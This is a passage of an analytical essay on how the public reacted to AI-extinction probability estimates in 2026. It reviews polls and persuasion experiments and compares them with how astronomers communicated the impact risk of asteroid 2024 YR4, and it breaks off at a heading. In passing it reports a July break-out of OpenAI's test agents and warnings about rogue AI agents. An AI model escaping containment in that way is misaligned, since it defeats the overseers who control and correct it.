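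In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown. That figure doesn't measure how many people knew Hubinger's estimate. A company that asks for limits on its own product may also be more convincing than a probability estimate.

The July break-out of OpenAI's test agents is an equally plausible cause of the change in opinion. Unlike the 10% estimate, it gave people a real event to picture. Quinnipiac introduced its results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", and Reuters mentioned both the break-out and Hubinger's estimate as background. The August Reuters/Ipsos figure already included any effect the break-out had had by then, so the three-point rise from that figure roughly measures the effect of everything that came afterwards, including Hubinger's post.

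Fear of job losses had been growing for much longer. Pew found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, and among Democrats from 58% to 75%. This fear may well have made people more negative about AI in general, but it is a weaker explanation for worry about extinction. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of workers who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell from 48% to 31%, according to YouGov, while the share of Americans concerned about extinction rose from 36% in late 2024 to 43%.

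The headlines also had less room to create belief than their tone implied. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, calculated that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues. That quarter made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

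This fits the ranking experiment by Coleman and colleagues, in which extinction came sixth of eight issues. It also suggests that news might make people think about the risk more often, since a headline can't easily persuade someone who already agrees with it. To see that effect in a poll, researchers would need to repeat The Argument's question about the most important issues, rather than ask people again whether they are worried.

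### Polls from October

In October, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* carried a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. People judged several possible consequences of the growth of AI, and this is the share who saw a high risk of each:

| Consequence | High risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
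| People lose the ability to decide without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality grows | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

It is remarkable that a third of the country saw a high risk of extinction. The two consequences at the top of the list had already begun or were ones people could expect to meet at work. Democrats were again more worried about extinction than Republicans, by 40% to 24%.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found in the same month that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten wanted the government to treat human control of AI as highly important. One respondent quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He then brought up the film *Terminator*, in which, he said, robots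 "came back and killed everybody". People can hold both fears at once, and a pollster who asks about only one will get answers partly shaped by the other.

These polls show that Americans were still uneasy a month later. They don't show whether any rise in September lasted, because neither figure repeats a question from September. Politico's 37% who saw at least a significant risk is close to the 33% who saw a high risk in October, but the polls used different wording, lists and panels, so the four-point gap isn't evidence of a change in opinion.

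### Measuring the coverage as well as the worry

These pollsters all measured opinion but not news coverage. The psychologist Marco Lauriola's study of Italy in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, measured both, comparing newspaper headlines about nuclear war with people's perception of the risk. This design lets researchers see whether worry rises and falls with the headlines and, if the measurements are frequent enough, which changes first.

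This design can't easily separate the effect of the headlines from the effect of the events they reported. A threat from Moscow would have produced more headlines and more fear on the same day, and Italians would have had good reason to be afraid even with fewer headlines. Editors also respond to their readers, so fear can increase coverage just as coverage can increase fear. The design is most useful when coverage and danger don't move together, for example when newspapers drop a story while the danger continues. If worry then falls, the coverage was probably sustaining it.

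September 2026 offered a brief chance to look for an effect of the headlines before Amodei's essay appeared. Hubinger's number was in the news from 9 September, the essay came out on the 12th, and nothing about AI had changed in between. A pollster who had been asking YouGov's question every day could have looked for a rise over those three days and compared the answers with counts of the headlines that carried the figure and of those that mentioned only Coxon's warning. But millions of people saw the two posts together, and only an experiment that randomly gives some people the number and others the warning without it can separate their effects.

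## What happens when people are shown extinction warnings in experiments?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three large experiments in which they randomly assigned some participants to read warnings about AI. They were more interested in testing the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing than in whether the warnings frighten people.

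### The distraction claim

Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that attention should go to harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers out of wages. They accused company laboratories of using research reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part in AI Impacts' survey, told Scientific American that vague notions of extinction were serving as a "smokescreen". A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday.

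The warnings of September 2026 revived the argument. Six days after Hubinger's post, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "highly convenient" for avoiding known harms. Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Two days later, the subheading of Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) made the same charge. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* complains that the more people discuss what AI might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do now.

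These writers mean different things by distraction. They could mean that readers worry less about present harms, that newspapers give those harms less space, or that lawmakers spend less time on them. Some also mean that companies intend this. Alexander (2026) disputes that last claim in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, pointing out that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that researchers outside the big companies are just as worried. His evidence includes AI Impacts' 2024 survey, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance. But sincere warnings can crowd out other news just as easily.

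*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. For each supposed effect, critics have to show that it happens, that talk of extinction causes it, and that it draws attention away from present harms. Critics say, for example, that the warnings bring in investment. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then gave people more reason to worry about extinction.

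### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes people worry less about its immediate harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them afterwards to fit the results.

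In each experiment, three groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about catastrophe, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would be the same across groups.

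Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about catastrophe differed from the control group's.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
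| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they were testing 69 hypotheses, and with that many, a few p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance.

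The warnings modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point.

Six of the seven differences for present harms are also positive, though only the one from February is clearly more than chance. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in how significant people in the May experiment thought present harms would be, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is the paper's best evidence for distraction. When Hoes and Gilardi asked again in June with more people, the rating rose slightly, and that result is precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Even the May result may not mean that people cared less, because someone who has just read about the end of humanity may think a deepfake less significant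 by comparison and still want it banned.

In all four groups of the June experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though only existential harms could kill everyone. This fits the idea that people who judge a loss by feeling hardly notice its size.

The paper's title says flatly that warnings "do not distract", but in the text Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which describes the May result better. Hoes was more careful still in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* then presented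 this as a finding that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

### What critics can still say

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human-like, interprets the Zurich experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A reader can give every problem a high rating, but a newspaper has a limited number of reporters and a legislature a limited number of days, so extinction could push other harms aside there even if no reader worried less about them.

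The experiments were also short. People read five headlines and answered questions straight away, whereas critics are worried about months of coverage.

Researchers could test the claim that extinction stories displace other coverage by counting stories on deepfakes, discrimination and data centres in the same outlets before and after 9 September 2026. If those stories became rarer as extinction coverage grew, that would support the critics' claim. Before 2026, extinction probably took up too little space to displace much, judging by Allaham and colleagues' counts.

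The Contrarian, however, describes the September warnings as good news in one respect, because more lawmakers were talking seriously about regulation and states and cities were taking new action. Warnings about extinction may therefore bring attention to AI that critics can use for other purposes, but they may equally produce laws that deal only with superintelligence. Finding out would require reading the bills.

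### An evening at Harvard

An audience at Harvard had a longer exposure to extinction warnings than reading five headlines. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke there for 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, as they describe in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

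Kestin and Soares asked people for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven boxes. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who completed both surveys.

After the talk, the audience's median estimate moved from the 40–60% box to the 60–80% box, or from 50% to 70% if each box counts as its midpoint. Of the 89 people who answered, 61% chose the same box both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more because it is the 45th answer in order, and it shifts a whole box when that one answer moves to the next box. The headline "Talk raises audience's estimate from 50% to 70%" would therefore be accurate but would mislead readers about most of the audience.

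| How much people had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' views changed most, probably because the arguments were new to them. The fall among self-described experts amounts to two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to weigh the counterarguments, but the group is too small to show this. They asked only in the second survey how much people had heard before, so someone shaken by the talk might have looked back and decided that they had known very little, which would produce part of the same pattern.

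The audience was unusual because people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before Soares began, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed. Less interested people might be harder to persuade, or their views might change more because fewer of them would agree at the start.

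The bigger weakness is the lack of a control group who answered both surveys without hearing the talk. Some of the rise could come from thinking about the question for an hour, or from a wish to please the speaker, who was also one of the researchers. Kestin and Soares could have created a control group by randomly sending half of the audience to an unrelated lecture and surveying everybody twice. Some of the 40 people who answered only the first survey may also have left unconvinced.

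The same weakness affects tests of real news stories by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tracks public awareness of extinction by AI. In *AI x-risk in the news*, people rated their concern from 0 to 10 before and after an item from a news outlet. After one from the Economist, the typical rating rose by more than 2.5 points, about eight times the effect Hoes and Gilardi measured on their ten-point scale for AI's capability to cause existential harm. A whole article should affect people more than headlines do, and the questions were different. But people who answer the same question before and after reading an alarming article can easily guess what the researchers hope to see.

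Who takes part can also affect the results. *Paper Summary* describes an earlier study by Alexia Georgiadis, of the same group. One of its readers warned that people recruited through Prolific are unusually liberal and educated unless researchers correct for it, and said that 74% of them had voted for Biden over Trump. Hoes and Gilardi also used Prolific but balanced their samples for ideology.

### One victim or many

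Extinction warnings are usually about everyone, but charities have long believed that a story about one person moves people more. Tabi Ward tested this for AI in an honours thesis, which Ward's team summarises in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. The team wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons, with one version of each about an individual victim and another giving statistics on the scale of the problem. Each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one story, and the team measured their concern before and after.

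Concern rose whichever story people read. It rose only 0.06 points more when the story was about an individual victim, equivalent to six more readers in a hundred moving up one step. Ward's team concluded that the individual stories had a larger effect entirely because they were more vivid.

The summary's text says people found the stories with individual victims more vivid than the statistical ones, but a chart caption says they found them less vivid. The text must be right, because the statistical stories raised less concern and the team attributed this to their being less vivid. The caption is probably a slip.

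The result is also less useful for writing about extinction than it looks, because there are no real victims to interview. The most compelling story in the experiment, about someone killed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, was the only one the team had invented rather than taken from the news. That suggests fiction can work. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* was doubtful, because extinction scenarios seem to backfire when they become too specific. Each added detail gives a sceptical reader something new to find implausible.

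Studies of charity appeals don't agree on the effect either. According to *The elusive power of the individual victim*, experiments that measure donations have generally found that describing one victim works better, while those that measure support for a policy have generally found that describing a group does. The paper's own experiments found no difference. Since people who warn about AI mostly want laws rather than donations, the research on policy may be more relevant to them.

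Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) noticed that one known victim and many unknown ones differ in several ways, any of which might explain the effect. They concluded that vividness mattered less than the proportion of people at risk who could be saved. Rescuing a girl trapped in a well saves everyone at risk, whereas making a road safer saves a few of the millions who drive on it. By that reasoning, extinction should move people a great deal because it threatens everyone, but by the reasoning of Ward's team it should move them little because it has no identifiable victim. Nobody has tested the two explanations against each other with extinction as the subject.

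### Jobs, children or extinction

Ward's team compared ways of telling a story, while *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared subjects. It surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which of 18 short messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

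Of the six message themes, jobs did best, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Extinction also came low in the ranking experiment by Coleman and colleagues.

Forced choices show which messages people prefer but not how persuasive each one is, so extinction could come last and still persuade many people. Three messages are also few to represent a whole theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about a chatbot therapist, without which its average would have been zero, the middle of the scale. One or two clumsy sentences about extinction could have had the same effect. The study also relied on people reporting what would move them to act, which takes less effort than acting.

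Trippenbach and colleagues had an interest in the question because they work for organisations that want to mobilise the public. It is less clear that they wanted this result, since they take extinction by AI seriously and would presumably have preferred to find that warnings about it work.

They offer three reasons why such warnings fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate anything that grows exponentially, and they struggle to care about a danger with no connection to their lives. The survey tested none of these reasons. They also cite web search data showing very little interest in "AI extinction" after the famous warnings of 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, after news of suicides linked to chatbots.

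The autumn of 2026 is hard to reconcile with this account, because Coxon's warning drew a huge audience and politicians responded within days. Trippenbach and colleagues had already discussed a similar exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which influenced opinion on nuclear war. They attributed its influence to the fact that its audience knew pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities. The Hugging Face attack may have given the public a comparable real example for AI.

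If people find jobs and children more compelling than extinction even when they must choose, talk of extinction is unlikely to make them forget those subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues want more concern about AI, while critics like Lennard want less talk of doom. The survey supports the critics' preference for talking about present harms, but it undermines their fear that talk of extinction distracts people from those harms. Campaigners who want to regulate AI would do well to talk about present harms, though readers don't seem to need much reminding of them.

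### Fear and fatalism

Climate change researchers have worried for longer that warnings can backfire. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported in 2011 that dire messages could reduce belief in global warming, because they contradict people's belief that the world is just. Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole's 2009 paper on climate images was titled "Fear Won't Do It". In 2000, Kim Witte and Mike Allen reviewed many experiments on frightening health campaigns and found that strong fear changed behaviour most when the message also convinced people that they could do something effective, and otherwise mainly made them defensive.

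Merry and Mattingly, in *Framing the climate crisis*, cite all three and ask whether fatalism has spread in practice. They used software to analyse how journalists and environmental groups described the reports of the UN's climate panel from 2013 to 2022. The reports grew more alarming, but the tone and content of the coverage changed little. Merry and Mattingly interpret this as the political system under-reacting to new information. In September 2026, by contrast, reporters quickly adopted the most frightening version of what two researchers had written.

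In the Zurich experiments, warnings about AI raised ratings of existential harm on average, so there was no general backfire. A minority may still have become more dismissive, as Feinberg and Willer would predict for people with a strong belief in a just world. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't vary whether the headlines offered a remedy, which is the factor that matters most according to Witte and Allen.

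Coxon's thread did offer a way to reduce the threat, as he thought American companies could agree to slow down together. A headline like "more than 10% chance AI could kill all humans" leaves this out and gives only the threat. Based on the health research, that should make people more defensive than the thread did. Coleman and colleagues found, though, that most Americans don't start out as fatalists about extinction.

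### The missing experiment

Researchers have varied the topic of a warning, its victims and its length. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies only the number, giving some readers "more than 10%" and others "a real chance" in an otherwise identical report. Without such an experiment, nobody can say how much of the alarm in September 2026 came from Hubinger's figure.

Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could write one short news report about a safety researcher's warning, with the same speaker, outcome and ten-year period throughout, and randomly assign people to one of five versions:

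- an unrelated news story
- the warning with "a real chance"
- the warning with "more than 1%"
- the warning with "more than 10%"
- the warning with "more than 30%"

The three figures are necessary because a single one can't show whether its size matters. If 1% and 30% alarm people equally, readers are responding to the presence of a number, or only to the outcome, as Sunstein's probability neglect implies. If alarm rises with the figure, they are paying attention to its size. If "a real chance" alarms people as much as 30% does, leaving out the number would frighten them more than Hubinger's estimate did. To interpret that result, the researchers would also need to ask each reader what probability they think the person in the story meant.

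Experiments should measure several responses, because a reported probability may change one and not another. Readers could estimate the risk, rate their worry, rank extinction among other issues and say whether they would share the story. If only the estimate changes, that might only be anchoring. Asking again a month later would show whether any effects lasted.

The sample would have to be large, because swapping a phrase for a number should move people less than Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did, and those moved people by about 0.25 points on a five-point scale compared with reading nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points, the researchers would need about 2,300 people for each version, or about 11,300 in all, assuming answers typically vary by about 1.2 points. That is only slightly more than the three Zurich experiments had together.

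Many Americans now know that someone at Anthropic said 10%, so they would have that figure in mind even when reading the version that says "a real chance". The researchers could run the same experiment on a danger with no famous estimate, such as an engineered plant disease that destroys the world's crops. If the number mattered for the crops and not for AI, it had probably affected the AI readers before the experiment.

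## How do astronomers report the chance of an asteroid impact?

Astronomers also publish alarming probabilities, but they calculate them from repeated measurements. On 18 February 2025 NASA estimated a 3.1% chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Six days later it lowered the estimate to 0.004%. The asteroid is between 40 and 90 metres wide, big enough to destroy a city but far too small to threaten humanity.

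### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

ATLAS, a NASA-funded telescope survey, discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 from Chile on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed closest to Earth. Three computer systems, run by NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and an Italian group called NEODyS, soon put the chance that it would hit Earth in 2032 at about 0.05%, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA's planetary defence office. Telescopes around the world then tracked it, making 504 observations from 63 stations in less than six months (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*).

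The table combines figures from Borzych, NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) and ESA's running log of updates (ESA, 2025).

| Date | NASA | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% | about 0.05% |
| 28–29 January 2025 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 7 February | 2.3% | – |
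| 18 February | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 20–21 February | 0.28% | 0.16% |
| 24–25 February | 0.004% | 0.001% |

CNN (2025) explained that the agencies' figures differed because they use different tools to calculate the orbit. NEODyS gave 2.3% on the day NASA gave 3.1%. The full moon was also a major reason for the peak, because it made the sky too bright to see the asteroid from 9 to 15 February. NASA then reached 3.1% after adding only two new positions to its data. Over the following days, observations from some of the largest telescopes on Earth brought the figure down.

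An asteroid of this size hits Earth every few thousand years on average and could severely damage a local region, according to ESA (2025). The asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 was only about 20 metres wide, but it damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people.

### Why the chance rises before it collapses

Astronomers can't know exactly where an asteroid will be in eight years, so they calculate a range of possible positions, which usually forms a long, thin strip in space. The chance of impact is roughly the share of that strip that Earth covers. Each new observation makes the strip shorter. As long as Earth is still on it, Earth covers a larger share, so the chance goes up. Once the strip no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to zero.

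Suppose the asteroid will miss Earth, which is about 12,800 km wide, by 200,000 km. Suppose also that every position on the strip is equally likely and that each round of observations halves the strip's length.

| Round | Possible positions, in km from Earth | Length of strip | Chance of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400,000 to +880,000 | 1,280,000 km | 1% |
| 2 | −100,000 to +540,000 | 640,000 km | 2% |
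| 3 | −20,000 to +300,000 | 320,000 km | 4% |
| 4 | +100,000 to +260,000 | 160,000 km | 0% |

The chance quadrupled and then vanished only because astronomers learned more about where the asteroid was going, while its course stayed the same. A real strip of possible positions has no sharp ends, because the asteroid is more likely to be near the middle than far out, so the real figure was 1.5% and then 0.28% on its way down.

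For the first three rounds of observations, an asteroid that was going to hit Earth would look the same as one that was going to miss. In the fourth, the estimated chance of impact for the one that was going to hit would rise to 8%, then to 16%, and so on up to 100%. In round 3, 4% would be the right figure for both asteroids, because nobody could yet tell them apart.

Astronomers have no reason to publish a higher figure before the next observations. Suppose the chance is 2% and each round of observations halves the strip of possible positions. The asteroid is as likely to be in the half without Earth as in the half with it, so the chance will go to either 0% or 4%, which average to the published 2%. Of a hundred asteroids that start at 1%, about 50 will reach 2%, about 25 will reach 4%, and about one will hit.

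Sources seem to disagree about how often an asteroid's chance of impact rises at first. ESA says it often does, while Universe Today's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Was Earth's First Real-Life Defense Test* reports that new observations lower the chance for 99.9% of newly discovered asteroids. Both could be roughly right, because asteroids whose chances fall at once never make the news, so people hear only about those whose chances have already risen.

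Astronomers could even estimate how likely the reported chance of impact was to rise. Around the full moon of 12 January, Davide Farnocchia of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated future observations and found a 70% chance that the figure would pass 1%. On 18 February ESA (2025) told the public that the rise was "an expected result". This was hard to take in, and one reader calculated in a comment on ESA's blog that if the chance kept growing at the same pace, it would be over 50% by 2032.

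As the strip shifted away from Earth, the chance that the asteroid would hit the moon instead rose from 0.8% in February 2025 to 4.3% in June. By then the asteroid was too faint to observe, so the figure stayed there until the James Webb Space Telescope picked it up again. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports that the asteroid will miss the moon.

### Apophis

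The closest earlier case was Apophis, an asteroid about 350 metres wide that astronomers first saw in June 2004, lost, and found again that December. *Potential impact detection for Near-Earth asteroids* (Chesley, 2006) describes how the chance that it would hit Earth in April 2029 rose from 0.02% on 20 December to 0.4% on the 23rd, 1.6% on the 24th and 2.7% on the 27th. That day a survey called Spacewatch found the asteroid in images it had taken in March, and the longer record of observations ruled out the 2029 impact.

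Astronomers also looked for 2024 YR4 in old images. It should have been visible in 2016, and one set of frames from that September covered the place where it would have been if it were on course to hit Earth. Nobody found it there, but it would have been barely bright enough to show up. Under rules the impact-monitoring centres had agreed for such cases, the empty frames didn't count as evidence that the asteroid would miss.

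Apophis also shows that a calculated probability can be wrong. The March images implied that it would pass between 7.5 and 12.7 Earth radii from Earth's centre. A month later, radar put the distance between 4.0 and 7.2. The ranges didn't overlap, and Chesley traced the discrepancy to errors in the positions measured from the images. Apophis would miss Earth in both cases, but the first calculation had understated the uncertainty.

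### The Torino scale

Even an accurate probability doesn't tell people how much attention to pay, since a 3% chance of losing a city is less serious than a 3% chance of losing a continent. The Torino scale, which Richard Binzel of MIT created and the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999, rates each object from 0 to 10 based on its chance of impact and the energy it would release.

- **Level 0** means that the chance is effectively zero or the object is too small to matter.
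- **Level 1** is a routine discovery with "no cause for public attention or public concern", in the wording published by The Planetary Society.
- **Level 3** means at least a 1% chance of a collision capable of localized destruction.
- **Level 8** means that such a collision is certain.
- **Level 10** means a certain collision that could cause a global climatic catastrophe and "threaten the future of civilization as we know it", as quoted by LSU Law.

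Almost every asteroid stays at level 0 on the Torino scale, and two or three a year reach level 1. 2024 YR4 reached level 3, the highest since Apophis, which reached level 4 because it was larger. Binzel said in Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* that 2024 YR4 was too small to go above level 8, even if an impact became certain. Level 10 means a threat to civilisation, but not necessarily extinction.

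Astronomers reworded the Torino scale in April 2005, after five years of what *Impact risk scale revised* (Adler, 2005) called "frequently controversial warnings". The old description of levels 2 to 4, "meriting concern", had alarmed people more than astronomers expected. Binzel said that frightening people was the opposite of what he had intended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asteroid Danger Scale Revised to Be Less Alarming*. Those levels are now described as meriting "attention by astronomers", and the new text emphasizes that further tracking will almost always bring the level down to 0. MIT News reported that the calculations stayed the same.

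Under the new wording, an object at level 3 still merits attention from the public and officials if the encounter is less than ten years away. 2024 YR4 met that condition, with almost eight years to go, but Apophis, with more than 24 years to go, would not have.

### How the press covered it

Journalists produced well over a hundred reports on 2024 YR4, and Borzych judged most of them factual. But he was working in the NASA office that had handled the communications, and he doesn't say how many reports contained errors. In his worst example, an amateur published a fairly accurate map of the strip where the asteroid might land, and a newspaper redrew the strip to cross several countries that weren't on the original. Smaller papers then copied the mistake.

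Some coverage exaggerated the size of the danger. Borzych's list includes a Tech Times story about a "world-breaker" asteroid and a YouTube video about whether 2024 YR4 was "going to kill us all". The term "city-killer" in Live Science's headline *Chance of 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4 smashing into Earth rises yet again* was roughly accurate. The Express wrote that NASA had doubled the chance of an impact. The estimate had doubled, but the wording could sound as if the asteroid had moved closer.

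CNN called 2024 YR4 "the riskiest asteroid ever detected", which is true only if risk means probability. Apophis had nearly the same chance of hitting Earth, but it is almost six times as wide and probably has about 200 times the mass. CNN's description overlooked the size of the potential loss, whereas the mistake people make with extinction estimates is to overlook the probability.

The press covered the fall in 2024 YR4's impact probability as readily as the rise. Live Science added the drop to 1.5% at the top of its story within a day, and Smithsonian magazine's *The 'Riskiest Asteroid Ever' Is No Longer a Threat* quoted Binzel saying "That's zero folks!" The correction to The Atlantic's car-crash comparison got much less coverage, and Bloomberg dropped its story about the correction. The asteroid update got more coverage because it was news in its own right, it came within days, and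 NASA and ESA announced it as prominently as they had the rise.

Nobody appears to have published a study of how the public reacted. Wier (2026) plans interviews and an online questionnaire about asteroid risk but has no results yet, and a questionnaire so long afterward couldn't easily measure how worried people were at the time. Without polls from January and February 2025, there is no way to tell whether a 3% chance of losing a city frightened people more than a 1% chance had.

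### What only a calculated probability can do

The three asteroid centres' figures differed by less than one percentage point at the peak, and a week later all three were close to zero. They converged because gravity is well understood and astronomers kept getting new observations. Astronomers can test their model every clear night by checking whether the asteroid is where they predicted. Estimates of extinction from AI, which mostly come from expert judgment, have no such test. The Forecasting Research Institute's worried and sceptical groups gave estimates that were far apart, and no observation is due that would force them to agree.

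Anybody could also look up which observations had led NASA to raise its estimate from 2.3% to 3.1%. If Hubinger raised his from "more than 10%" to "more than 15%", he might have seen new evidence or merely thought about the question longer.

The fall of 2024 YR4's impact odds to zero gives no reason to expect estimates of AI risk to do the same. Earth covered only a small part of the strip where the asteroid might pass, so the chance of a miss was always about 97% or better. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% should likewise expect that estimate to fall to zero nine times out of ten, but someone who puts it at 90% should expect this only one time in ten, and nobody knows when the uncertainty will shrink.

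### What doesn't need an orbit

The way officials reported the risk did much to keep the asteroid story accurate. They gave every figure with the event, the cause and the exact day, so no reporter could attach the probability to a different date, as several did with Hubinger's. ESA also advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact means a 99% chance of a miss.

The astronomers had also agreed in advance who would speak and when. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which the United Nations endorses, issues a warning when an object more than 10 metres wide passes a 1% chance of impact. After the three centres compared their results, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave a single figure of 1.3%. A group of space agencies that plans missions to deflect asteroids announced that it would next review the case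 in late April or early May, when the asteroid would fade from view, or sooner if the risk rose sharply. Readers therefore knew when to expect a better-informed decision. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) ended the warning on 24 February.

AI forecasters could copy the single source, the shared scale and the announced date, but each would help them less than it helps astronomers. On the announced date, they could offer a new round of opinions but not a better measurement. Somebody would have to decide whose probability to put on the scale, because published figures differ widely. People would also have to trust the source. NASA gains nothing whether an asteroid is dangerous or harmless, whereas many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it.

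Relying on a single official source can also mean that the public isn't told some things. NASA chose not to publish its early work on how to deflect 2024 YR4. Patrick Michel, who leads the science on an ESA asteroid mission, later said in Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* that a deflection by 2032 was "not infeasible" but would have left no room for error. He said officials hadn't really told the public this because they were "pretty sure the risk would be removed".

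## Should such numbers be published, and in what form?

When NASA gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth, other astronomers could redo the calculation from the same observations, but nobody can do that for Hubinger's "more than 10%" because he gave no calculation. Critics think that numbers like his mislead politicians and the public. Forecasters reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but vaguer ones.

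### No past cases, no theory, no track record

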